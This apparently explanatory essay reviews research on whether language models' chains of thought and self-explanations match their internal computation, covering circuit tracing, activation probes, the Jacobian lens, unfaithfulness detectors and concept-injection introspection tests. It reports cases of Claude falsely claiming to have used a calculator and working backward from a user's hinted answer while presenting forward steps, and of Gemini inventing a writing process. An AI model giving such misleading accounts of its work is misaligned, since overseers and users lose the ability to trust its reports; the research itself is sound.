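The first line of the account is partly right, because Claude did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. The whole account also justifies the answer, which may be all the user wanted.

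Anthropic comments that Claude seems unaware of its own strategy. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude learning to add and to explain addition separately. Both are reasonable guesses, but the experiment shows only that Claude's explanation differs from its computation. A model with some access to its steps might still give the textbook explanation when asked a short question, because that is what people usually want. The evidence also covers only one kind of sum in a model from 2024.

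### Three pieces of written reasoning

Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 after giving the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which it wrote out its reasoning first. In the first case, it needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it finding the square root of 64, which is 8, and using that to write 0.8, so the written step matched a step inside the model.

In the second case, Claude needed the cosine of 23423, which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that Claude was guessing. They call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speaking without caring whether what one says is true.

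Anyone who knew what tools Claude had could have spotted that its claim about the calculator was false, even without the graph. The conclusion that Claude was guessing depends on the graph and is less certain, because the method could have missed a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest, for example, that Claude might have favoured certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

In the third case, Claude had the same cosine to find and then had to multiply it by 5. This time the user said that he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to reach 4. The graph showed the reverse order. Claude had taken the 4 from the user's message, divided it by the 5 that it was about to multiply by, and written the result as the cosine:

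$$4 \div 5 = 0.8 \quad\text{(inside)}, \qquad 0.8 \times 5 = 4 \quad\text{(on the page)}.$$

The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so a reader making a rough check might well have accepted 0.8.

In the third case, suppressing the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" group of features moved Claude's answer away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the number that the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at whatever number the user gave. In the square-root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 was 8 and reached the right answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

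An ordinary hint test, which changes the user's suggestion, would have revealed Claude's dependence on it without examining the internal computation. Tracing that computation also showed how the hint affected the steps. Claude worked backward from the suggested answer to get a number, then presented that number as a step toward the answer, so its explanation reversed the order of its reasoning as well as omitting the hint's influence.

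The graph doesn't explain why Claude used the hint. That depends partly on attention, and the graphs take the attention patterns from the original model as given. They can show that information about the 4 reached a later position, but not why it did. For some behaviour, what they leave unexplained includes the central step. When Claude names the opposite of "small", for instance, part of the computation seems to happen through a change in where the model attends.

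Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They also had a clear idea of what they were looking for in the three reasoning cases. The cases show that a model can work backwards and then present the steps in forward order, but not how often this happens. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs, so other researchers can look for more cases in open-weight models.

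### When the answer becomes readable

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it took a few hours to understand the graph of a prompt with tens of words. Reasoning models write thousands of words, so researchers studying longer reasoning usually look just at when the answer first becomes readable in the activations. If it is readable before the model starts to reason, the written steps may not have produced it.

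Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; what is A?" The models had seen three worked examples, so they wrote out the steps in a fixed form: B is 2 + 3, so B is 5, so A is 1 + 5, which is 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and text position to read each letter's value. The table gives the best probe's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

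| Puzzle | Value | Before the reasoning | Once it had begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 36% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 51% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A | 18% | 97% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | A | 18% | 100% |

With ten possible digits, 18% is not far above guessing. The probes usually became accurate a few tokens before the model wrote the number. When a puzzle included a value that wasn't needed for the final answer, no probe identified it correctly more than 44% of the time, which suggests that the model didn't compute it.

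Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one puzzle into another. This could change the final answer when they copied activations at the written steps, but not at the original question. They conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation, which is fair for the order of the steps and the intermediate results. But when one of these models writes "A = 1 + 5, A = 6", the text doesn't show how it added 1 and 5, and the 36 + 59 case suggests that the method might be unfamiliar.

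In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: by using a probe on the activations, by interrupting the model and making it answer, and by having another model read the text so far and judge whether it had reached a conclusion.

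On the MMLU questions, the probe and the interrupted model were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe was over 90% confident of the final answer from the first step, and its confidence didn't change. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

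Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning that they improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap was also smaller on the harder questions, but it was still 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.435 on MMLU.

The researchers call the unneeded reasoning "performative". However, one of their own examples shows that a model can still change its answer after the probe detects it. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe became 90% confident of the answer that would be right in Python 2. Then the model noticed which version the question was about, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer. If the researchers had stopped at 90% confidence, they would have dismissed the reasoning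 that corrected the mistake. A model may still be genuinely checking its answer after the probe becomes confident, just as a person may check a strong hunch.

Still, the checking rarely changed the answer on easy questions. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

The models' expressions of doubt were more informative than the rest of the text. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% in the others. They write in the abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the model's internal confidence, which is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. The results were mixed when they checked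 whether each expression of doubt occurred near a change in the probe's prediction.

### Does difficulty explain the difference?

One study found that the model computed its answers as it wrote, and the other found that answers were ready at the start. The obvious way to reconcile these findings is by how difficult the tasks were for the model. A history term that is hard for a person may be easy for a model that has read about it many times, because recalling it can take a single forward pass. A sum with several dependent steps may need more than one.

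The best support comes from comparing models on the same questions. On MMLU, the probe could read the answer of the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, almost immediately. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Since the questions were identical, the difference must lie in the models. This result also fits the 2023 finding that a model relied on its written steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions.

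Difficulty probably isn't the only thing that affects when a model works out an answer. In the first row of the table from Kudo and colleagues, the model needed only to add 1 and 2, which a model of that size can presumably do in one pass. Yet the probes could read the answer before the reasoning began only 36% of the time. The worked examples given to the model had the steps written out, so it may not have needed to do the sum early. The expected form of the answer could therefore matter as well as the model's ability.

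The two teams also used different probes. Kudo and colleagues' probes read one position at a time, so they could in principle have missed an answer spread across the text. In Boppana and colleagues' tests, simple probes of that kind performed near chance, and only probes that combined information from many positions succeeded. This is less of a concern for Kudo's results because the puzzles had a fixed layout and each position had its own probe, whereas Boppana's probes had to work anywhere in a long and varied text. The copying experiment also suggests that the answer came from the written steps.

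A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not be using it. The answers that Boppana and colleagues obtained by interrupting the model help address this problem, because the model itself had to produce them. They show that the model could have answered early, but not that it ignored everything it went on to write.

### Words a model is disposed to say

A probe can find only what a researcher has trained it to look for. A newer method tries to list whatever words a model's activations are pushing it towards, including words it never writes. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, which holds that people can report the information that is available to many parts of the mind at once.

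Earlier methods applied the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to the activations of a middle layer. This works badly if the middle layers store concepts in a different form. Other researchers trained a translation for each layer to match the model's final output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Gurnee's team objected that these translations tend to skip ahead to the final answer. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a method might give "Austin" when the researcher wants to see "Texas".

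Gurnee's team instead measured influence. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a middle layer would alter the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers, or activations, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The fraction is how much the last layer changes for each small change in layer $\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many texts. Multiplying a middle layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranking of words. A word ranks high if the activations make the model more likely to say it, now or later.

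This is useful for checking reports because it separates what a model is ready to output from what it does output. If "professor" ranked high throughout a chain of thought that never mentioned the professor's hint, a researcher would have reason to investigate. She could then weaken or strengthen the corresponding direction in the activations and see whether the answer changed. Barez and colleagues consider this an advantage over the earlier methods, which were of little use for interventions. Researchers also insert concepts into a model's activations to test whether the model detects them.

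Without such an intervention, the ranking is only suggestive. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warns that the lens readings are not evidence that the model uses the information. The lens also relies on an average, although the effect of a change varies between prompts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the influence the lens measures falls on a few positions a short way ahead, so the lens may be poor at detecting plans for much later in the text.

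The lens also reads single tokens, which can be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which might stand for a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism". A step that no single word expresses would be even harder to read. When Claude added 36 and 59, it relied heavily on the estimate "somewhere near 92", which no single token expresses. Because the lens finds what a model could put into words, it may miss the steps that the model can't describe.

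### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from the inside

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used the lens to sort faithful chains of thought from unfaithful ones in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They started with questions for which they had an example of each, compared the activations for the two, and used the lens to find words related to the difference. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful reasoning. They then used a simple classifier to label other chains of thought based on how strongly the activations matched such words, in which layers, and how the match changed during the reasoning.

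They scored the new detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples. One of their five data sets was 87.5% unfaithful, so a detector that called everything unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time on that set, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The new detector averaged about 75% with activations from Qwen3-4B and 74% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 66% and 64% for the best rival method for each model. It did best on the set built from planted hints (85% and 88%) and worst on biomedical questions (64% and 62%).

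The detector also did far better than language models that judged only the text, but those judges had just 7 or 8 billion parameters. In METR's experiment, a much stronger judge caught 99% of the responses that used a clue. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a strong judge might not need the activations.

A more serious problem is that most of the reasoning was not written by the models whose activations were recorded. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains of thought to Qwen and Llama and recorded the activations as those models read them, but other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of the text. In those cases, the activations can reflect only the question, the text, and how Qwen or Llama processed them.

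The labels have a similar limitation. In the hint set, a chain of thought counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and in the other sets human experts assigned the labels. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize candid or well-grounded writing. It could still help pick out suspicious cases, and Wang and colleagues say that its output is a diagnostic aid, not ground truth. To compare a model's reasoning with the computation behind it, they would need to record the activations of the model that wrote the text as it wrote, then alter them to see whether the answer changed.

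## Whether models can detect their own internal states

Researchers can read a model's activations with a probe or a lens, but asking the model would be much easier. To test whether asking could work, several teams have changed something inside a model and then asked it about the change. Because they made the change themselves, they know what a correct report would be.

### Two conditions for self-access

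In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report must depend on its internal states in a way the input alone can't explain. Second, the report must come from a state that is *about* another internal state, as the thought "I was only guessing" is about an answer.

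Some tests fail to establish that models have privileged access to their internal states. In 2025 Li Ji-An and colleagues used a model's activations to sort sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups. After seeing some sentences labelled by group, the model could label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the representations of the input words did at least as well as the model on one version of the task. They also built new labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unconnected with what the sentences meant. On these labels, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. Both sets of labels came from the model's activations, so it had probably relied on the meaning of the sentences in the original task.

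The other condition is harder to test, because everything a model does depends on its activations. A model that classifies a film review as hostile uses activations that represent hostility, but we wouldn't say it is examining them. A model might also report correctly on its activations without monitoring them. Singh and colleagues imagine, for example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations passes a threshold.

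Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 4. The usual measure of their size is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A researcher adds 9 to the first and 1 to the second, which gives 12 and 5, with a size of 13. A rule that reports tampering whenever the size exceeds 10 would catch this. But it would also report tampering if an ordinary sentence produced 8 and 15, with a size of 17, and it would miss a change from 3 and 4 to 4 and −3, because the size would still be 5. The rule detects large activations, which only sometimes result from tampering.

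A reliable tripwire of this kind could still help someone check whether a model has been altered. But it could be used only for that, and finding out how a model reached an answer requires asking many other questions.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models with a method called concept injection. To get a pattern of activations for "bread", he recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. Writing the result as $v$, he added it to one layer's activations $h$ while the model dealt with an unrelated prompt:

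$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey counted a response as a success only if the model named the concept and had reported the injection before mentioning it. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

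Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models Lindsey tested, detected injected concepts about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 trials, so the false-alarm rate is probably well below the 20% detection rate. Injecting concepts also did not make the models say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

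Most trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The successful reports contained details that nobody could check, such as descriptions of how the thought felt, and he warns that the models may have made these up.

He admits that he did not directly show that the models had a state about another state, though he designed the question to make this more likely. If he had asked what the model was thinking about, an impulse to say "bread" could have produced the right answer by itself. It is less obvious how that impulse could produce a "yes" when the model is asked whether a thought was injected. A tripwire could produce that "yes", however, so the design doesn't exclude the rule that Singh and colleagues imagined.

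Another of his experiments is closer to asking a model to explain an answer. He inserted the word "bread" where it didn't belong in Claude's side of a conversation, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

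This shows that a model's account of what it meant to say can draw on more than the text. Claude's second answer was still false, because the experimenter had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. Claude was much like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected, except that the experimenter had also tampered with Claude's equivalent of memory.

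### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. They measured how often the models detected an injection separately from how often they named the injected concept. The table shows the highest rates they found at any layer.

| Model | Said it detected an injection | Named the right concept |
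|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

In a few dozen trials with no injection, neither model reported one. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of which concept the researchers had injected. If Qwen had detected the concept even roughly, its wrong answers should have been related to the right one, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not identify what it was.

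Three further experiments support this conclusion.

- They stopped the injection before the model began its reply. It still said that it had detected something about as often, but when they had altered the later layers it named the right concept much less often.
- They replaced the "Ok" in the model's earlier turn with the injected word itself. This helped the model name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection.
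- They measured how soon a guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, whereas right ones came later, after about 43 words in one setting.

The obvious explanation is that the injection pushes the model to talk about bread until it eventually says the word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people invent explanations for something real.

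They also found that some of the detections weren't genuine. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better layers, a strong injection led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it could feel that it had hands. At the better layers, it still reported injections in itself more often than it gave any of these false answers, so a tendency to say yes probably explains some of the detections but not all of them.

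### Suggesting the concept in the prompt

Lindsey's models only had to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could pass this test just by detecting that something was unusual, so they added trials with unchanged activations and a prompt that began with a string of sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi."

Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9% of the trials with a real one and in 48.5% of those with only the suggestive prompt. It never reported one when the researchers had done nothing. This seems to be strong evidence against the idea that the model detects tampering with its activations, but the model had no way to report that the prompt had been manipulated, and it may have chosen "injected" as the less inaccurate of the two available answers.

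Singh and colleagues also ran a version with that third option and report that the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers under one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
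| Suggested it in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often for a real injection as for a suggestive prompt, so it was somewhat sensitive to the difference. But when it reported interference after a real injection, it identified the right kind only about half the time. It also answered "nothing" in 55% of the trials in which the manipulation was written at the top of the prompt. Llama may therefore not have understood the task, which makes its other answers harder to interpret.

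*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. It counts a model that detects an internal change as introspecting if the model's report depends on the change through an internal route and is not just a direct translation of the change into words. This definition is reasonable, and some of the open-weight models probably meet it some of the time. But a model could meet it while knowing only that something is wrong, and such a model couldn't explain its reasoning.

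### How a model comes to say yes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that produce its answer when it is asked whether something has been injected. They found features in later layers, which they call gates, that push the model to answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, each respond a little to injections in a particular direction. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "Yes".

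Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the gates directly. With an injection in place, returning the gates to their normal activity cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from an injected run into one without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Naming the concept depended on largely different parts of the model, as Lederman and Mahowald's results suggested.

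These experiments are good evidence against the objection that an injection merely pushes the model towards "yes". If it did, an injection in the opposite direction would push the model towards "no". But for 23.3% of the pairs that Macar and colleagues made from easily detected concepts, an injection in either direction triggered detection. They also showed that detection didn't depend only on the size of the injected pattern, so Gemma's method is more complicated than the threshold rule.

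The mechanism may still be a tripwire, though one with many triggers. If the model answers "No" by default and abnormal activations suppress that answer, this would explain how it can detect an injection without knowing what was injected. It might also explain some of the false alarms from suggestive prompts, if those prompts disturb the same features. Neither stage requires a state that represents another state, although the model may have such states elsewhere.

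Models learn to answer this question correctly late in training. Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B saved at different points. The early versions often said yes, whether or not there had been an injection. False alarms fell to around zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations that is linked to refusing requests, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%.

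Not every model can report changes to its internal states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. He measured how often their answers rated an altered run as more likely to be altered than an unaltered one. The models scored 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet a probe could identify the altered runs in two of the models with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model he trained specifically to report such alterations did so almost perfectly. Another model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence differed between altered and unaltered runs. The models therefore contained information about the alterations that they had not learned to put into words.

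### Finding the altered sentence

Rubin and colleagues altered OLMo 3 32B's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one, a question that a tendency to say yes can't help it answer. Early in training, the model did no better than chance, though a probe could already find the sentence. The released base model, which has had no preference training, was right 89.6% of the time. This is compatible with the finding about preference training, because a model can learn to identify the altered sentence without having learned when to deny that anything was altered.

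The high score depended on where Rubin and colleagues made the alteration. When they made it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, at the same relative strength, the model found the sentence only 37.7% of the time.

The alteration also left a trace in untrained networks with random weights. With an even stronger alteration, a probe reading the activations just after the list of sentences identified the altered one 31.5% of the time. After another 256 tokens, it did so 21.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 11%. These networks have not learned anything about sentences or themselves. The trace persists because their design carries a large disturbance forward to later tokens.

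So a trained model only needs to learn to connect a mark that is already there with a sentence number. Similarly, a person can pick out the one wet envelope among nine without learning anything about the letters inside. Rubin and colleagues note the same limit. Their results don't rule out introspection, but a model that can locate a disturbance need not have any wider access to its own computation.

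### Reporting preferences that came from training

Researchers can also train a preference into a model and ask the model to describe it. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues did this in 2025, and Singh and colleagues call their finding the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. The method resembles policy capturing, except that the researchers chose the weights themselves.

Researchers invented 100 people, each choosing among items of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators, that differed in five features. Each person had a random weight for every feature, so the models couldn't guess the weights from common sense. A flat buyer might have a weight of 70 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 examples of these people's choices without showing them the weights. In new conversations, they had the models choose for the same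 people and separately asked how much each feature mattered.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the models' choices, and the target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the models reported, and those behind their choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights reported by untrained models, and those behind the trained models' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The figures are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The trained models' reports contained information about the weights that the untrained models' reports lacked. The trained models could not have inferred this information from their earlier choices, because those choices were in other conversations.

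That separation makes it unlikely that the models were observing themselves decide. A model asked in a new conversation how it weighs features cannot access the activations from its earlier choices. It might generate a few hypothetical choices and infer its weighting from them. Or training it to choose like the buyer might also have taught it a fact about him, such as "he likes high ceilings". Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility of stored self-knowledge. The same doubt arose about the people who reported how they had weighed the features of homes.

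A second round of training, on examples of accurate reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that this training had not covered. It also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. This result is also consistent with both explanations, since a model could get better at retrieving stored facts about itself.

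For many purposes it doesn't matter which explanation is right. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives too much weight to an applicant's postcode can use an accurate answer whatever its source. But an accurate report of how much weight a model gives each factor doesn't show what steps the model took.

### Predicting and inferring one's own behaviour

Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to information about itself. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

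This is a real advantage over the outsider, but a model could gain it by simulation, as Binder and colleagues note. If someone asks whether its answer to 24 × 36 would be an even number, it could work out 864 internally and then reply that it would. The outsider can't do this, because it might work the sum out differently. But a pupil who predicts her answer by doing the sum hasn't shown that she knows how she does it.

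Siyuan Song and colleagues reported negative results in two papers from 2025. In one, some fairly small models failed to introspect about their own knowledge of language. In the other, they argued that a test of introspection should require a model to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, not just one particular outsider. They showed that some apparent cases of introspection fail this stricter test.

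In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models two questions about their own workings. They accept one of the resulting examples as a minimal kind of introspection, and the stricter test matters for that example. In the other, the model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process. It said that it had brainstormed, pictured the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". It can't read aloud, and it had no opportunity to revise before it replied. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating what human writers say about their work.

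The other question was about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing that token at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

When choosing between two tokens that score 2 and 1, a model picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 66% of the time at 1.5. The software applies the temperature after the last layer, so the model has no direct access to it. At a low temperature, Gemini reasoned that its recent replies had been consistent and unsurprising, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it answered incorrectly.

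Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct answer because the temperature setting affected the text, and the text affected the estimate. They see no such causal connection between the elephant poem and the story of how Gemini wrote it. But anyone can read the text that connects the temperature to the estimate, so Lindsey's definition excludes such cases. Ferrara describes how Song and colleagues checked for this by testing whether a second model could do as well from the same output. If it can, the first model's report may be accurate, but we learn nothing from it that we couldn't have worked out ourselves.

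### From one state to a sequence of steps

Suppose Claude correctly explained that it added 36 and 59 by estimating that the sum was near 92 and separately finding that it ended in 5. To report this from its own activations, it would have to identify both intermediate results, recognise that it reached them in parallel, and know that both contributed to the answer. Detecting an injected concept does not show that a model can do any of these things.

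Detecting injected concepts may not be even a first step toward explaining how a model reached its answer. Gemma's mechanism responds when something is abnormal, so a mechanism like it would not respond while a model adds two numbers in its usual way. Naming injected concepts may not help either. If models name a concept mainly because the injection pushes them to say the word, the same process can't help them report a step like "somewhere near 92", which has no word of its own.

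Lindsey's experiment with "bread" is more encouraging, because it shows a later answer depending on an earlier internal state that is not in the text. The experiment concerned only a single word and whether Claude had meant to say it. The next step would be to test an intermediate result in a real problem, such as "Texas" in the question about Dallas. After the model had answered "Austin", a researcher could replace "Texas" with "California" in the model's earlier internal state and ask how it had reached its answer. If the model said "by way of California", it would be reading that earlier state. If it still said "Texas", it might only be inferring it from the question.

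## Explanations that predict behaviour, and training for them

Someone who relies on a model's explanations may care less about where they come from than about whether they help predict what the model will do next. If the loan officer says she turned down an applicant because of two missed payments, her manager can expect her to be more likely to approve a similar applicant who never missed one. If she turns that applicant down too, her explanation has probably misled her manager.

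### The prediction test

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this idea into a measurement. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about a slightly different patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions, then

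$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Suppose the predictor is right 80 times out of 100 without the explanations and 86 times with them. The explanations reduced the errors from 20 to 14, so the normalised gain is 6/20, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The topics included medical diagnosis, whether an employee would soon quit, and moral dilemmas about road accidents. For the second question in each pair, they chose another case from the same data set that differed from the first in at most two features. This avoided the strange cases that can arise when researchers change features at will.

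Every model's explanations helped the five predictors. On average, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations helped most with questions about diabetes (42.8%) and least with the moral dilemmas (6.0%).

Even a perfect explanation couldn't have produced a gain of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that a predictor who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 77.8%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, a little under half of that.

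In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve into the men. The model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but its second answer broke the principle it had stated.

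### Someone else's explanation

An explanation might help a predictor only because it offers a sensible reason for the answer, which an outsider could also give. Nisbett and Wilson had therefore proposed comparing people's explanations with those of observers. The researchers made a similar comparison by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

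| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The outsiders' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, although the outsiders had no information about how the first model had reached its answer. Most of the benefit therefore didn't require self-knowledge.

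The models' own explanations still did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. Part of the advantage could have come from models reading their own chains of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write any before answering, also had a small advantage.

A model could also have this advantage without access to how it reached a particular answer. Suppose Claude generally gives more weight to chest pain than GPT does. When asked to justify a diagnosis, Claude will stress chest pain, which will help someone predict its other diagnoses. But Claude might have written the same justification if someone else had made the diagnosis. A researcher could test this by showing Claude its own answer in a new conversation, attributing it to another model, and asking for an explanation. If that explanation helped just as much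 in predicting Claude's other diagnoses, Claude's general views would be enough to account for the advantage.

### Good predictions from a false account

The prediction test is well suited to checking claims about which factors matter, but much less so to checking claims about the steps taken. When the pupil who used the difference of squares claims to have done long multiplication, her answers can still be predicted from her false account, because both methods give the same product. Similarly, a friend who understands someone's tastes can predict what he will order at a restaurant without knowing what he thinks as he reads the menu.

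A true account can also score zero. If the pupil correctly says that she took 36 from 900, this won't help a teacher who could already work out that the answer was 864. A low score may therefore mean that an explanation was uninformative rather than unfaithful.

To test an account of the steps, a researcher needs questions on which different methods would give different results. People's mistakes can help show which method they used. A pupil who does long multiplication may forget to carry, whereas one who uses the difference of squares may misremember a square. With a model, a researcher can change an internal step and see what happens to the answer. If the model's explanation correctly predicted the results of many such changes, it would be much harder to dismiss as a good theory that an outside observer could have formed.

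### Training models to describe their workings

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to make predictions of this kind on three tasks, each with its own ground truth.

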